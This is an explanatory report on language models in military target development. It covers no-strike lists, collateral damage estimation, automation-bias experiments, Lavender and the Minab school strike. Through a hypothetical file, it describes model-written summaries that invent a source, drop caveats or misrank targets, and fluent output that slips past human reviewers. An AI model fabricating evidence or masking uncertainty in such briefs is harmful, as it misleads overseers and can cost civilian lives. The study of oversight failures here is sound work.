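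The same limit applies to errors of fact that recur across folders. If one misread report affects 40 folders, vetting them will take at least two sessions, and an agency may correct the folder it happens to question and pass the others. Likewise, if a model turns "possibly" into "is" slightly too often, a reasonable analyst could defend many of the individual sentences, but the proportion of firm statements across all the folders will be too high.

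### Don't these reviews already cope with human error?

The military built these reviews to catch mistakes that analysts have always made, such as overstating evidence, copying old entries and confusing places with similar names. According to Just Security, US forces reportedly relied on an outdated map before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a warning, printed in bold in the 2016 standards, that carelessness in target development "can result in outcomes that have negative strategic repercussions". An agency that opens a source report can find a false citation whether a person or a program wrote the citation.

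Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further, describing the Minab error as one AI would be unlikely to make, because people overlooked changes in satellite images and public information that a simple internet search could have found. This is a good argument for giving reviewers software that searches widely for contrary evidence. It's a weaker defence of machine-written summaries, because a model that only condenses the five notes on Mill Road never searches for the college.

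Model errors also spread differently from human ones. Different analysts have different habits, and colleagues may learn whose work needs a closer look. When one model drafts all the folders, the same weakness can appear in every one. However, analysts who copy the same incorrect database entry will also repeat its mistake.

Reviewers also lose a source of information when a model writes the target description. Under the 2016 standards, the person who develops the target remains responsible for it. A reviewer can ask an analyst who wrote the description what they saw and why they dropped the word "possibly", but an analyst who used a model may not know. Any explanation the model generates on request is new text, not a record of how it processed the report.

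Reviewers may also be looking for the wrong signs. A rushed analyst often leaves traces, such as a blank field, a missing serial number or an awkward sentence, but a model can produce a complete, well-written entry that contains a false citation. Inventing an intercept would be serious misconduct for an analyst, so reviewers have had little reason to suspect that a tidy folder contains an invented one.

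The biggest practical difference may be the number of targets. The guideline of about 20 per session dates from a time when people wrote the folders. If software lets the same staff draft five times as many, the agencies will have to add people, spend less time on each target, or review a smaller share of the targets. The 2018 rules already allow the last option.

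## Which errors would no-strike lists, collateral damage estimation and final identification catch?

These checks would not reliably catch any of the five errors in the Torvale file. The best chance is a recent photograph of the building, which could expose the stale fact. The no-strike list would protect the college on Mill Road only if somebody had added it to the list. Collateral damage estimation predicts the harm around a target whose identity other people have already accepted.

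The newest public rules for no-strike lists and collateral damage estimation are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Pentagon restricts access to the current version, CJCSI 3160.01E of July 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites that version and still includes the no-strike process and five levels of estimation, so the 2015 structure has probably lasted even though some details have changed.

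### How a place enters the no-strike list

A place usually enters the no-strike list when an intelligence agency, military unit, ally or other government department nominates it. The nomination gives the place's name, coordinates and outline and, if known, the number of people there and their working hours. The intelligence centre responsible for that type of facility checks the nomination and its category code, a number that records what the facility does. The commander for the region approves the list. If a place seems to be at risk, the command can add it before anyone has verified it.

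Staff can also produce a first draft of the list by searching the military's facilities database for certain category codes. Civilian schools belong to the more sensitive of two groups, and technical and trade schools have their own code, 49630. The search would therefore find the Torvale college if its record were correct, but it would miss any building still listed as a military workshop, whatever its current use. The Minab school seems to have gone unprotected for a similar reason.

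Analysts can't review every area at once. If a target list exists, they use it to decide where to look for protected places first. Without one, they may work through urban areas by size, starting with the national capital and ending with towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

Whenever the no-strike list or a target list changes, the command must compare them, and staff must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. If the college had its own record, this comparison should reveal the conflict, at least when staff plot both lists on a map. The check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the wording of the target folder. A protected place inside a military base also needs its own record and outline, and staff must assume its function is protected unless someone confirms otherwise.

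A school can lose its protection if an armed force uses it for military purposes. Before a planned strike, staff add a second category code that marks the school as hostile, record the date and reason, and move the school from the no-strike list to a target list. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve the change. Forces can skip these steps if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the school.

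The 2015 text gives less detail on how a military site becomes a protected one. It recommends periodic reviews of places that have lost their protection, but after 12 months without signs of renewed civilian use, commands should have the protected entry removed from the database, leaving only the military one. If staff rely on a model's summary in such a review, an outdated fact stated in the present tense could look like evidence that the military use continues. The Torvale building has never had a protected entry, so somebody would have to notice the college and nominate it for one.

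A missing entry on the no-strike list removes a warning, but it doesn't make a civilian place lawful to attack. Analysts who estimate collateral damage must search recent imagery for civilian buildings that the list omits, so they may still find an unlisted school next to the target. If the target is a large base, they also identify what each part is used for, which could reveal a clinic among the barracks. If the target is a single building, they are more likely to accept the description in the target folder.

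### The five questions

Under the US method, staff must answer five questions before forces engage a target:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
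5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The question about identification used to require more of the analyst. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, worded it as "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID means positive identification. The Joint Chiefs rewrote the question in 2015 to reflect that identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. The analyst should confirm that somebody has identified the object, and must stop if nobody has.

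The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote to the new question that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, but they give no figures. If the footnote is right, most of these incidents begin with a mistake that the rest of the method isn't designed to find.

### The five levels

The method relies on each weapon's "collateral effects radius", the distance within which the weapon's effects, together with its expected aiming error, create an unacceptable risk to civilians. Analysts mark that distance around the target or its aimpoint and look for civilian objects inside the area. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If they find any, the estimate is "high" and they move to the next level, where they consider more specific weapons and place more restrictions on the attack.

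| Level | What it adds | Main data | Result of a low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirms identification and validity, then checks for civilian use, nearby civilian objects and hazards | One radius covering nearly all US conventional weapons, recent imagery, no-strike list | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | Considers precision-guided weapons as a group | The largest radius for such weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
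| 3. Weapon analysis | Considers a particular warhead, fuse and delivery system | The radius for that combination | That combination, or a precision warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4. Refined analysis | Considers how well nearby buildings resist blast | A radius for each type of building | Usually a delay fuse, so that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates the number of civilian casualties | Floor area, population density and time of day | Sometimes a limit on the time of attack |

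A low estimate still allows some risk. For levels 1 to 3, the limit is a 10% chance that a person standing unprotected in the open suffers a serious wound. For level 4, the limit is on blast damage to nearby buildings, on the assumption that civilians are indoors.

Only level 5 can produce a high estimate. In 2015, an estimate was high if the predicted casualties exceeded a cutoff in the operation's rules, and approval then moved to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it. Approval could also move to a higher authority for other reasons, such as political consequences or environmental hazards.

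A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, that the military stopped using these cutoff values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that commanders had been forced to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable because they had a number. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, criticised the cutoff of zero that applied during much of the campaign against Islamic State, saying it went far beyond what the law required and gave the enemy more time to commit atrocities. The threshold that now separates low from high at level 5 is not public.

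### What happens when the target is misidentified?

The casualty estimate for each building comes from a short formula:

casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1.0 for people who are outdoors, in a dual-use target, or indoors close to the explosion. It is 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half of the radius reaches.

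Suppose the Torvale building measures 100 by 50 feet and has two floors, for a total of 10,000 square feet. The population table in the public text is blank, so also suppose that it lists 12 people per 1,000 square feet for a college during the day. If the folder described the building as both a workshop and a college, and the whole building was within the radius, the estimate would be:

10 × 12 × 1.0 = 120

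If the folder describes the building only as a military workshop with no civilian staff, analysts skip this calculation for the building and look only at what surrounds it. If the folder correctly described the building as just a college, it would not be a valid target and the process would stop at level 1.

A school described as a barracks can count as the target instead of a civilian object, and the collateral damage estimate will then leave out its pupils. A prediction of 120 casualties would probably have required approval from a more senior official, but with a low estimate the strike can proceed without that review.

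Measures that protect people in neighbouring buildings can't protect the people inside the target. The Joint Chiefs list five such measures, including moving the aimpoint, changing the direction of attack and using other structures as shields. One of the most effective is a delay fuse that makes the warhead explode inside the target. At Torvale, a delay fuse could produce a low collateral damage estimate at level 4 for a bomb that goes off inside a college.

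A small detail in the target folder can change the level of estimate required. Under the 2015 rules, a target also counts as dual-use if civilians staff it, and every dual-use target needs a level 5 estimate. The official sample folder mentions civilian workers, which should trigger that estimate. An analyst who relies on a summary that omits them may see no reason to go to level 5.

### Which numbers are fixed, and which could a model supply?

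A technical group that serves all the US armed forces produces the radius tables from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, and rounds the values up to be conservative. It also accredits the software that analysts use. Analysts take a five-day course, must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam, and then need local certification. Schools run by NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material, according to the Joint Targeting School.

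A language model has no obvious role in these calculations, but analysts also need facts about the target and its surroundings, and some of those could come from a model's summary. No public source shows that staff use models for this.

| Part of the estimate | Where it comes from | Could it come from a model's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon radius | Fixed reference tables | No |
| Casualty factor | Fixed rules | No |
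| Distance to nearby buildings | Measurement on imagery | Unlikely |
| Floor area | Imagery or facility records | Possibly |
| People per 1,000 square feet | Regional population table | No, but the building's function determines which row applies |
| Building function | Database, imagery and reports | Yes |
| Hours of occupation | Reports on daily activity | Yes |
| Presence of civilian staff | Remarks in the target folder | Yes |

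One wrong word in a summary can affect the casualty estimate more than the precision of the tables. Suppose the outer part of the radius covers 4,000 square feet of a neighbouring building, and a quarter of the people there are counted as casualties. The table might list 1 person per 1,000 square feet for a warehouse and 20 for a school (these figures are invented). The software would correctly calculate 1 casualty if the summary describes a warehouse and 20 if it describes a school.

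The hours when a building is occupied also affect the collateral damage estimate. If the estimate is too high by day but acceptable at night, analysts can add the restriction "night attack only". A summary that omits evening classes could make the building look empty at night when it is crowded.

### What the method leaves out

The method has many limits, according to the 2015 text. It does not cover nuclear weapons or cyber operations, and staff don't have to use it for direct-fire weapons such as tank cannon and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It cannot account for people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and drivers, or for secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition. On flat, open ground, the dangerous distance can be significantly greater than the tables show.

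A US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how much these gaps can matter. Defense Daily reports that a bomb aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building also set off explosives planted by Islamic State, and that more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video monitoring for two days. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there, and the investigator concluded that he would not have approved it if he had known.

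The accuracy of the estimates is also disputed for correctly identified targets. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official and later an adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, said that the military never checks predicted deaths against actual ones because it rarely investigates on the ground. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, he used old census figures. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, reported differences between predicted and actual harm. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates the method, and that measuring the effect of one tool is generally impractical because so many things affect civilian casualties. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* notes that the 2010 study called for checking predictions against results and that a follow-up repeated the call in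 2018.

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the results of collateral damage estimation as ground truth or an exact science. Similarly, *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, presents the method as support for a decision, not a restrictive framework.

### Checks closer to the strike

**Coordinate measurement** establishes where the aimpoint is. Certified analysts use specialised imagery, preferably pairs of pictures that give depth, to measure its position and height. The 2015 text ranks the sources of coordinates by accuracy and treats some satellite imagery as too coarse for automated collateral damage tools. It combines the error in the target's measured location with the weapon's delivery error:

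total error = √(location error² + delivery error²)

If the location error is 5 metres and the delivery error is 12 metres, the combined error is 13 metres. For each input, the true value should fall within the stated distance 90% of the time. This calculation is a good check on whether a bomb will hit the intended building, but it doesn't show what the building is for. An analyst could locate the college on Mill Road to within a metre and still pass on the label "workshop".

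**A fresh look at imagery** is more promising. Before a strike, commands should ensure that the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate is no more than 90 days old. The force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the civilian objects nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) already included both limits. The rule doesn't require anyone to update the database entry, though.

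Either limit would give analysts at Torvale a much newer picture than the one from June 2022. They might see that the masts are gone, or that crowds arrive at regular hours. But a single image taken on a holiday could show a quiet two-storey building much like the old one. The analysts would also be looking mainly for civilian objects around the workshop, so they might not ask whether it was still a workshop.

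**Positive identification** takes place during target development and again before the attack. In the Joint Staff briefing, it requires "reasonable certainty" about both which building is being targeted and what it is used for. The 2015 text instead defines the term as an identification based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics, by means such as visual recognition, electronic signals and biometric data.

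Visual recognition works well for a tank or a missile launcher, whose appearance reveals its function. A crew can also match an ordinary building's shape and position to the picture in the folder and confirm that it is the building they were sent to attack, but this doesn't show that the folder's description of it is correct. To find out that the army has left, they would need to watch who comes and goes, or have someone check another source.

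**The power to abort** helps only if new information reaches someone who can act on it. The 2015 text mentions aborting a mission once, as an option when conditions prevent an attack from the recommended direction.

A doubt about identity can stop a strike at the last moment. In October 2001, a US drone followed a man whom its operators had identified as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer objected that they couldn't prove who the four people around him were, and the man drove away, according to Peter Gersten, who led the drone operations cell. Gersten regards this as a serious failure because US forces then chased Omar for years. But the lawyer could object only because people could watch live video and discuss it before anyone fired.

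Dynamic targeting may leave little time for such a discussion. Aircrew or ground observers may then make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded form of CDE that carries more risk. At least one person in the approval chain should be a certified analyst.

### Crewed aircraft and long-range missiles

If the sky is clear and the threat from air defences is low, an aircraft's crew may be able to observe the target building with a camera, report children outside and delay the attack. They can sometimes steer a laser-guided bomb away after release. But crews also drop satellite-guided bombs on coordinates supplied in advance, sometimes through cloud, and then they do little to help identify the building.

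A long-range missile aimed at fixed coordinates has no crew to notice a mistake. Unless a drone or another sensor is watching the target, the last identification happens before launch. A missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 68 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres. If it leaves at 07:45 and the Torvale college opens at 08:30, a building that was empty at launch may be full when the missile arrives at 08:53.

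Some missiles, including newer versions of the US Tomahawk, can receive new instructions in flight. This helps only if someone is still monitoring the target, recognises the mistake and can send a message in time.

Missiles don't put a crew in danger, and staff often plan missile strikes well in advance, so they have more time to check the target folder. But those checks have to be better, because no crew takes a last look at the target.

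### Running the five errors through each check

| Planted error | No-strike list | Collateral damage estimation | Coordinate measurement | Fresh imagery | Final identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dropped caveat | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Stale fact | Only if the college has an entry | Only through its imagery | No | Possibly | Possibly |
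| Wrong merge | Unlikely | If the building's dimensions conflict | If the coordinates conflict | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Skewed ranking | No | No | No | No | No |

The **invented fact** passes all five checks because none of them involves looking for the intercepted call. Observers might find that the building isn't a workshop and cancel the strike, but the false citation would remain in the folder and could mislead the next analyst.

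The **dropped caveat** makes these checks less likely to work, because staff have less reason to ask for more imagery or longer observation. The 2009 briefing counted facilities of unknown function among the protected objects, so recording the uncertainty could have placed the building in a protected category. The categories in the 2015 text don't include such facilities.

These checks are best suited to catching the **stale fact**, because they involve looking at the building as it is now. A no-strike entry for the college would be even better, because it could stop the attack without anyone interpreting a photograph.

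Analysts might catch the **wrong merge** if it brought in physical details from Torvale Cross. When they outline the target on an image, they could notice that the folder describes a large single-storey shed but the image shows two floors. If the merge moved only the report about the lorries, the outline and coordinates will both be correct and analysts will have no mismatch to notice.

None of these checks would catch the **skewed ranking**. Staff apply them to targets already on the target list, and a target can have accurate coordinates, a low collateral damage estimate and a correct identification while a more important one is ranked below the cutoff.

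## Do human reviewers notice a model's mistakes?

Human reviewers notice some of a model's mistakes, mainly when they can compare its answer with the evidence. In the closest military experiment, future US Army officers followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, and both groups had a picture to check. No published experiment seems to have tested intelligence analysts on machine-written target summaries, so any answer for targeting is an inference from other tasks.

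The main problem is automation bias, which includes accepting a machine's wrong output (an "error of commission") and missing something because the machine didn't flag it (an "error of omission"). The opposite problem, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called "algorithm aversion".

### Cadets and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from a nine-country survey of 9,000 adults described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

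Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

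The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

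The last row is the most useful for targeting. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, and the 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all of the rounds.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, little better than guessing. Civilians who couldn't tell the aircraft apart had some reason to take advice. Still, the difference in caution remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

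Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5%) than as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it couldn't help a cadet spot a wrong answer.

### Distrusting the machine too much

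Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This result is weaker than it looks because they counted participants as following the advice only if they switched answers. Someone who was right from the start, and whom the AI then agreed with, seems to count as having rejected the advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 "rejections" would make up almost 90% of those 258 rounds, and most were probably cases of agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

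The cadets were probably more accurate than the machine. Its advice was designed to be wrong about half the time, and the cadets' practice scores suggest that always following it would have made them less accurate.

Too much distrust can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A reviewer who has learned to dismiss machine output might dismiss a correct warning that a former workshop is now a college.

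### Professionals checking a language model's text

Checking a summary is harder than checking one label against one picture, because a summary contains many statements and the evidence for them is elsewhere. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) provides a closer comparison from medicine. In this experiment, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, were randomly split into two groups and given six written cases to diagnose. One group could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

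The doctors given error-free advice scored about 85% on average, and those given the altered advice scored about 73%. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small and used a now-old model, but it shows that expertise and AI training together don't reliably protect a reviewer from missing a model's mistakes. The doctors had an advantage over many readers of a target brief because they could see the facts of each case.

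Research on ordinary users suggests the same. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a January 2026 study from the Wharton business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking results or applying their own judgement. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. As Defense One describes them, neither study involved soldiers or intelligence analysts.

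### Missing what the model left out

The West Point experiment couldn't measure errors of omission. Participants always had an aircraft to identify, and in the rounds without advice they had no chance to revise their answer. An older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for these errors with a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people who watched the instruments without an aid.

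Of the errors planted in the Torvale summary, the dropped caveat is the closest to an omission, because the word that should prompt reviewers to ask a question, "possibly", is missing.

Omissions also affect targets that reviewers never open. A reviewer who correctly checks all 20 targets above the cut line will still miss the Torvale Cross depot, which lost its only report in the mistaken merge. An experiment in which people accept or reject a machine's suggestions therefore probably overstates how well they would supervise a ranked list.

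### What affects detection

**Earlier experience with a tool** can make reviewers more likely to miss its mistakes, because someone who has seen a hundred good summaries reasonably expects the next one to be good too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

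A more accurate model may therefore bring a smaller gain than its error rate suggests. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 10% of summaries and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so 2% of summaries go through with an error. A better model makes serious errors in only 3%, but reviewers check its work less carefully. If they catch half of those errors, 1.5% of summaries go through with one, which is an improvement. If they catch fewer than a third, more errors get through than with the first model. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real catch rates for targeting.

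GZERO Media (2026) relates one US soldier's experience that fits this pattern. Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came around and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. This is a single anecdote, and it doesn't show that he accepted any wrong suggestions. If 97% of the suggestions are right, a careful reviewer will also accept about 97% of them. It is more worrying that the targeter could see little of why the software had flagged the targets.

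Expertise seems to help, within limits. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study knew more about AI than the civilians did, but in the study's statistical model, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. In the larger nine-country survey, the relationship with AI knowledge was nonlinear, and people who knew a little were at particular risk of overconfidence. Knowing the subject is different from knowing about AI. An analyst who has studied Torvale for years might remember that the army left, while a newcomer would not, even if they knew exactly how language models fail.

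**Fluent wording** removes clues that reviewers are used to. An Air Force Research Laboratory paper, which Defense One also reports, warns that language models can remove signals about who wrote a text. If a model rewrites every analyst's notes in the same style, colleagues can no longer tell who wrote them and allow for that analyst's habits.

The software's interface may also matter. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry that a conversational interface encourages operators to treat a system as something like a human companion and to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on. They advise commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of the human and the machine as a single system.

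**Visible sources** help only if the reviewer opens them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people judging language model answers relied heavily on surface features, including length, formality and the number of citations. On this evidence, the invented intercept in the Torvale summary makes the sentences around it look better supported.

Reviewers who **judge before seeing the machine's answer** have their own answer to compare with it. Everyone in the West Point experiment did this, and most kept their first answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order mattered. But staff who begin with a model's summary lack the first answer that the cadets had, so the 8% figure may be too optimistic for them.

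### How long would a proper check take?

**Time** limits all the other safeguards, since a reviewer in a hurry can't open sources or form an independent view. The following budget is illustrative. If each target needs 30 minutes of checking, 1,000 targets need:

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 staff-hours

Finishing in 24 hours would take about 21 people working without a break, or about 42 working twelve-hour shifts. Neither estimate includes time for meals, handovers or a second opinion.

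Thirty minutes is not generous for a file like Torvale's. A reviewer might divide it like this:

| Task | Minutes | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the intercepted call | 5 | Invented fact |
| Compare each sentence with the note behind it | 8 | Dropped caveat |
| List the date of every first-hand observation | 4 | Stale fact |
| Check the place names in every note | 5 | Wrong merge |
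| Find repeated news reports and question the rank | 8 | Skewed ranking |

This assumes that the reviewer has access to all five notes and can search for the intercept in minutes, without a request to another agency. Even then, the reviewer wouldn't learn about the college in the half-hour, because none of the notes mention it.

If staff prepare the targets before a war, they can spread the checking over many days. Six or seven people could do 500 hours of checking in ten eight-hour days. The pace of the first day's strikes on Iran therefore doesn't prove that reviewers had only seconds or minutes for each target.

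The pressure on reviewers increases once the prepared list of targets runs out. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders start demanding new targets and asking how fast staff can generate them. Reviewers then have to check those targets on the same day as the strike, or close to it.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of hurried human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that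 the person was a man.

According to the same investigation, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred of its identifications by hand and finding about 10% of them wrong. Checking someone's sex would catch a few of those errors, such as when a phone had passed to a female relative, but it can't establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

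Kahn and colleagues partly support the denial. They write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. But if commanders accept a low level of confidence, reviewers can follow their instructions faithfully and still approve many wrong targets, and retraining the reviewers would do little to prevent this.

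No account describes Lavender as a language model. It reportedly scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, so its 10% error rate is not an estimate of the error rate of a machine-written summary. The length of the human review, however, is relevant to both. The Torvale summary has 53 words, so a reviewer with 20 seconds could read it once but not open any of the notes. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, compared with 500 hours for the half-hour check.

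### What does human approval guarantee?

US officials answer concerns about AI in targeting mainly by saying that people make the decisions, as Admiral Cooper did during the Iran campaign. This is consistent with the Army's targeting manual, which keeps commanders as the final approval authority, according to a commentary in Global Security Review. In Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people.

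Critics doubt that leaving the final decision to a person gives enough protection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that there is little reason to think people who double-check a model can catch every mistake. In June 2026, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates warned that "human in the loop" safeguards risk becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (Amnesty International, 2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain.

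The dispute reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on AI-enabled decision support and targeting tools, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, they said that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions that AI supports. No witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor source on how long US reviewers spend on a target.

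Both sides can be right about the facts. A commander can personally approve every strike, as doctrine requires, and base each approval on a summary that nobody has compared with its sources. Approval identifies who is responsible and gives that person a chance to refuse, but it doesn't make the description of the target true. Khlaaf's standard is also too strict as a test of whether review is worth having, since no reviewer catches every human mistake either. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, which counts against the claim that human review is always a rubber stamp.

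The formal US rules on human judgement, such as Defense Department Directive 3000.09, mostly cover autonomy in weapons, and a program that only writes a target summary isn't a weapon. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst calls this a "big change". The existing rule may have become weaker. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo "apparently" removed the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

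By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Defense One found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is taking steps to keep users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affect them. The former senior official suggested that, given the urgency of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place", and guessed that the AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users day to day.

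The companies that supply the models may not know whether reviewers notice mistakes either. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company worried most that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists, and the company had no way of seeing how the military used it. The Pentagon has since moved Maven to other suppliers' models, but that doesn't show how well its reviewers check them. To find out, the Pentagon would have to record how many known errors the reviewers catch and how long they spend checking.

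## What do the Minab school strike and Maven's early use in Somalia show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Published evidence suggests the cause was an old database record that still described the school as part of a military base. Staff missed several chances to correct the record before the strike. No public evidence shows that a language model invented the target. The figures from Maven's early use in Somalia concern image recognition and can't show whether it made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians.

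The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab. Most of the account below comes from anonymous officials who spoke to newspapers, and often from another outlet's summary of those stories. The satellite pictures are better evidence because outsiders can inspect commercial images themselves.

### How many people died?

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. The most detailed is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. O'Connor also gave 156 in late November. Bloomberg's investigation in September put the toll at more than 150, including 123 children, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026).

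Most of the higher figures are older. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cited Iranian officials who said more than 175 children and teachers were killed. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

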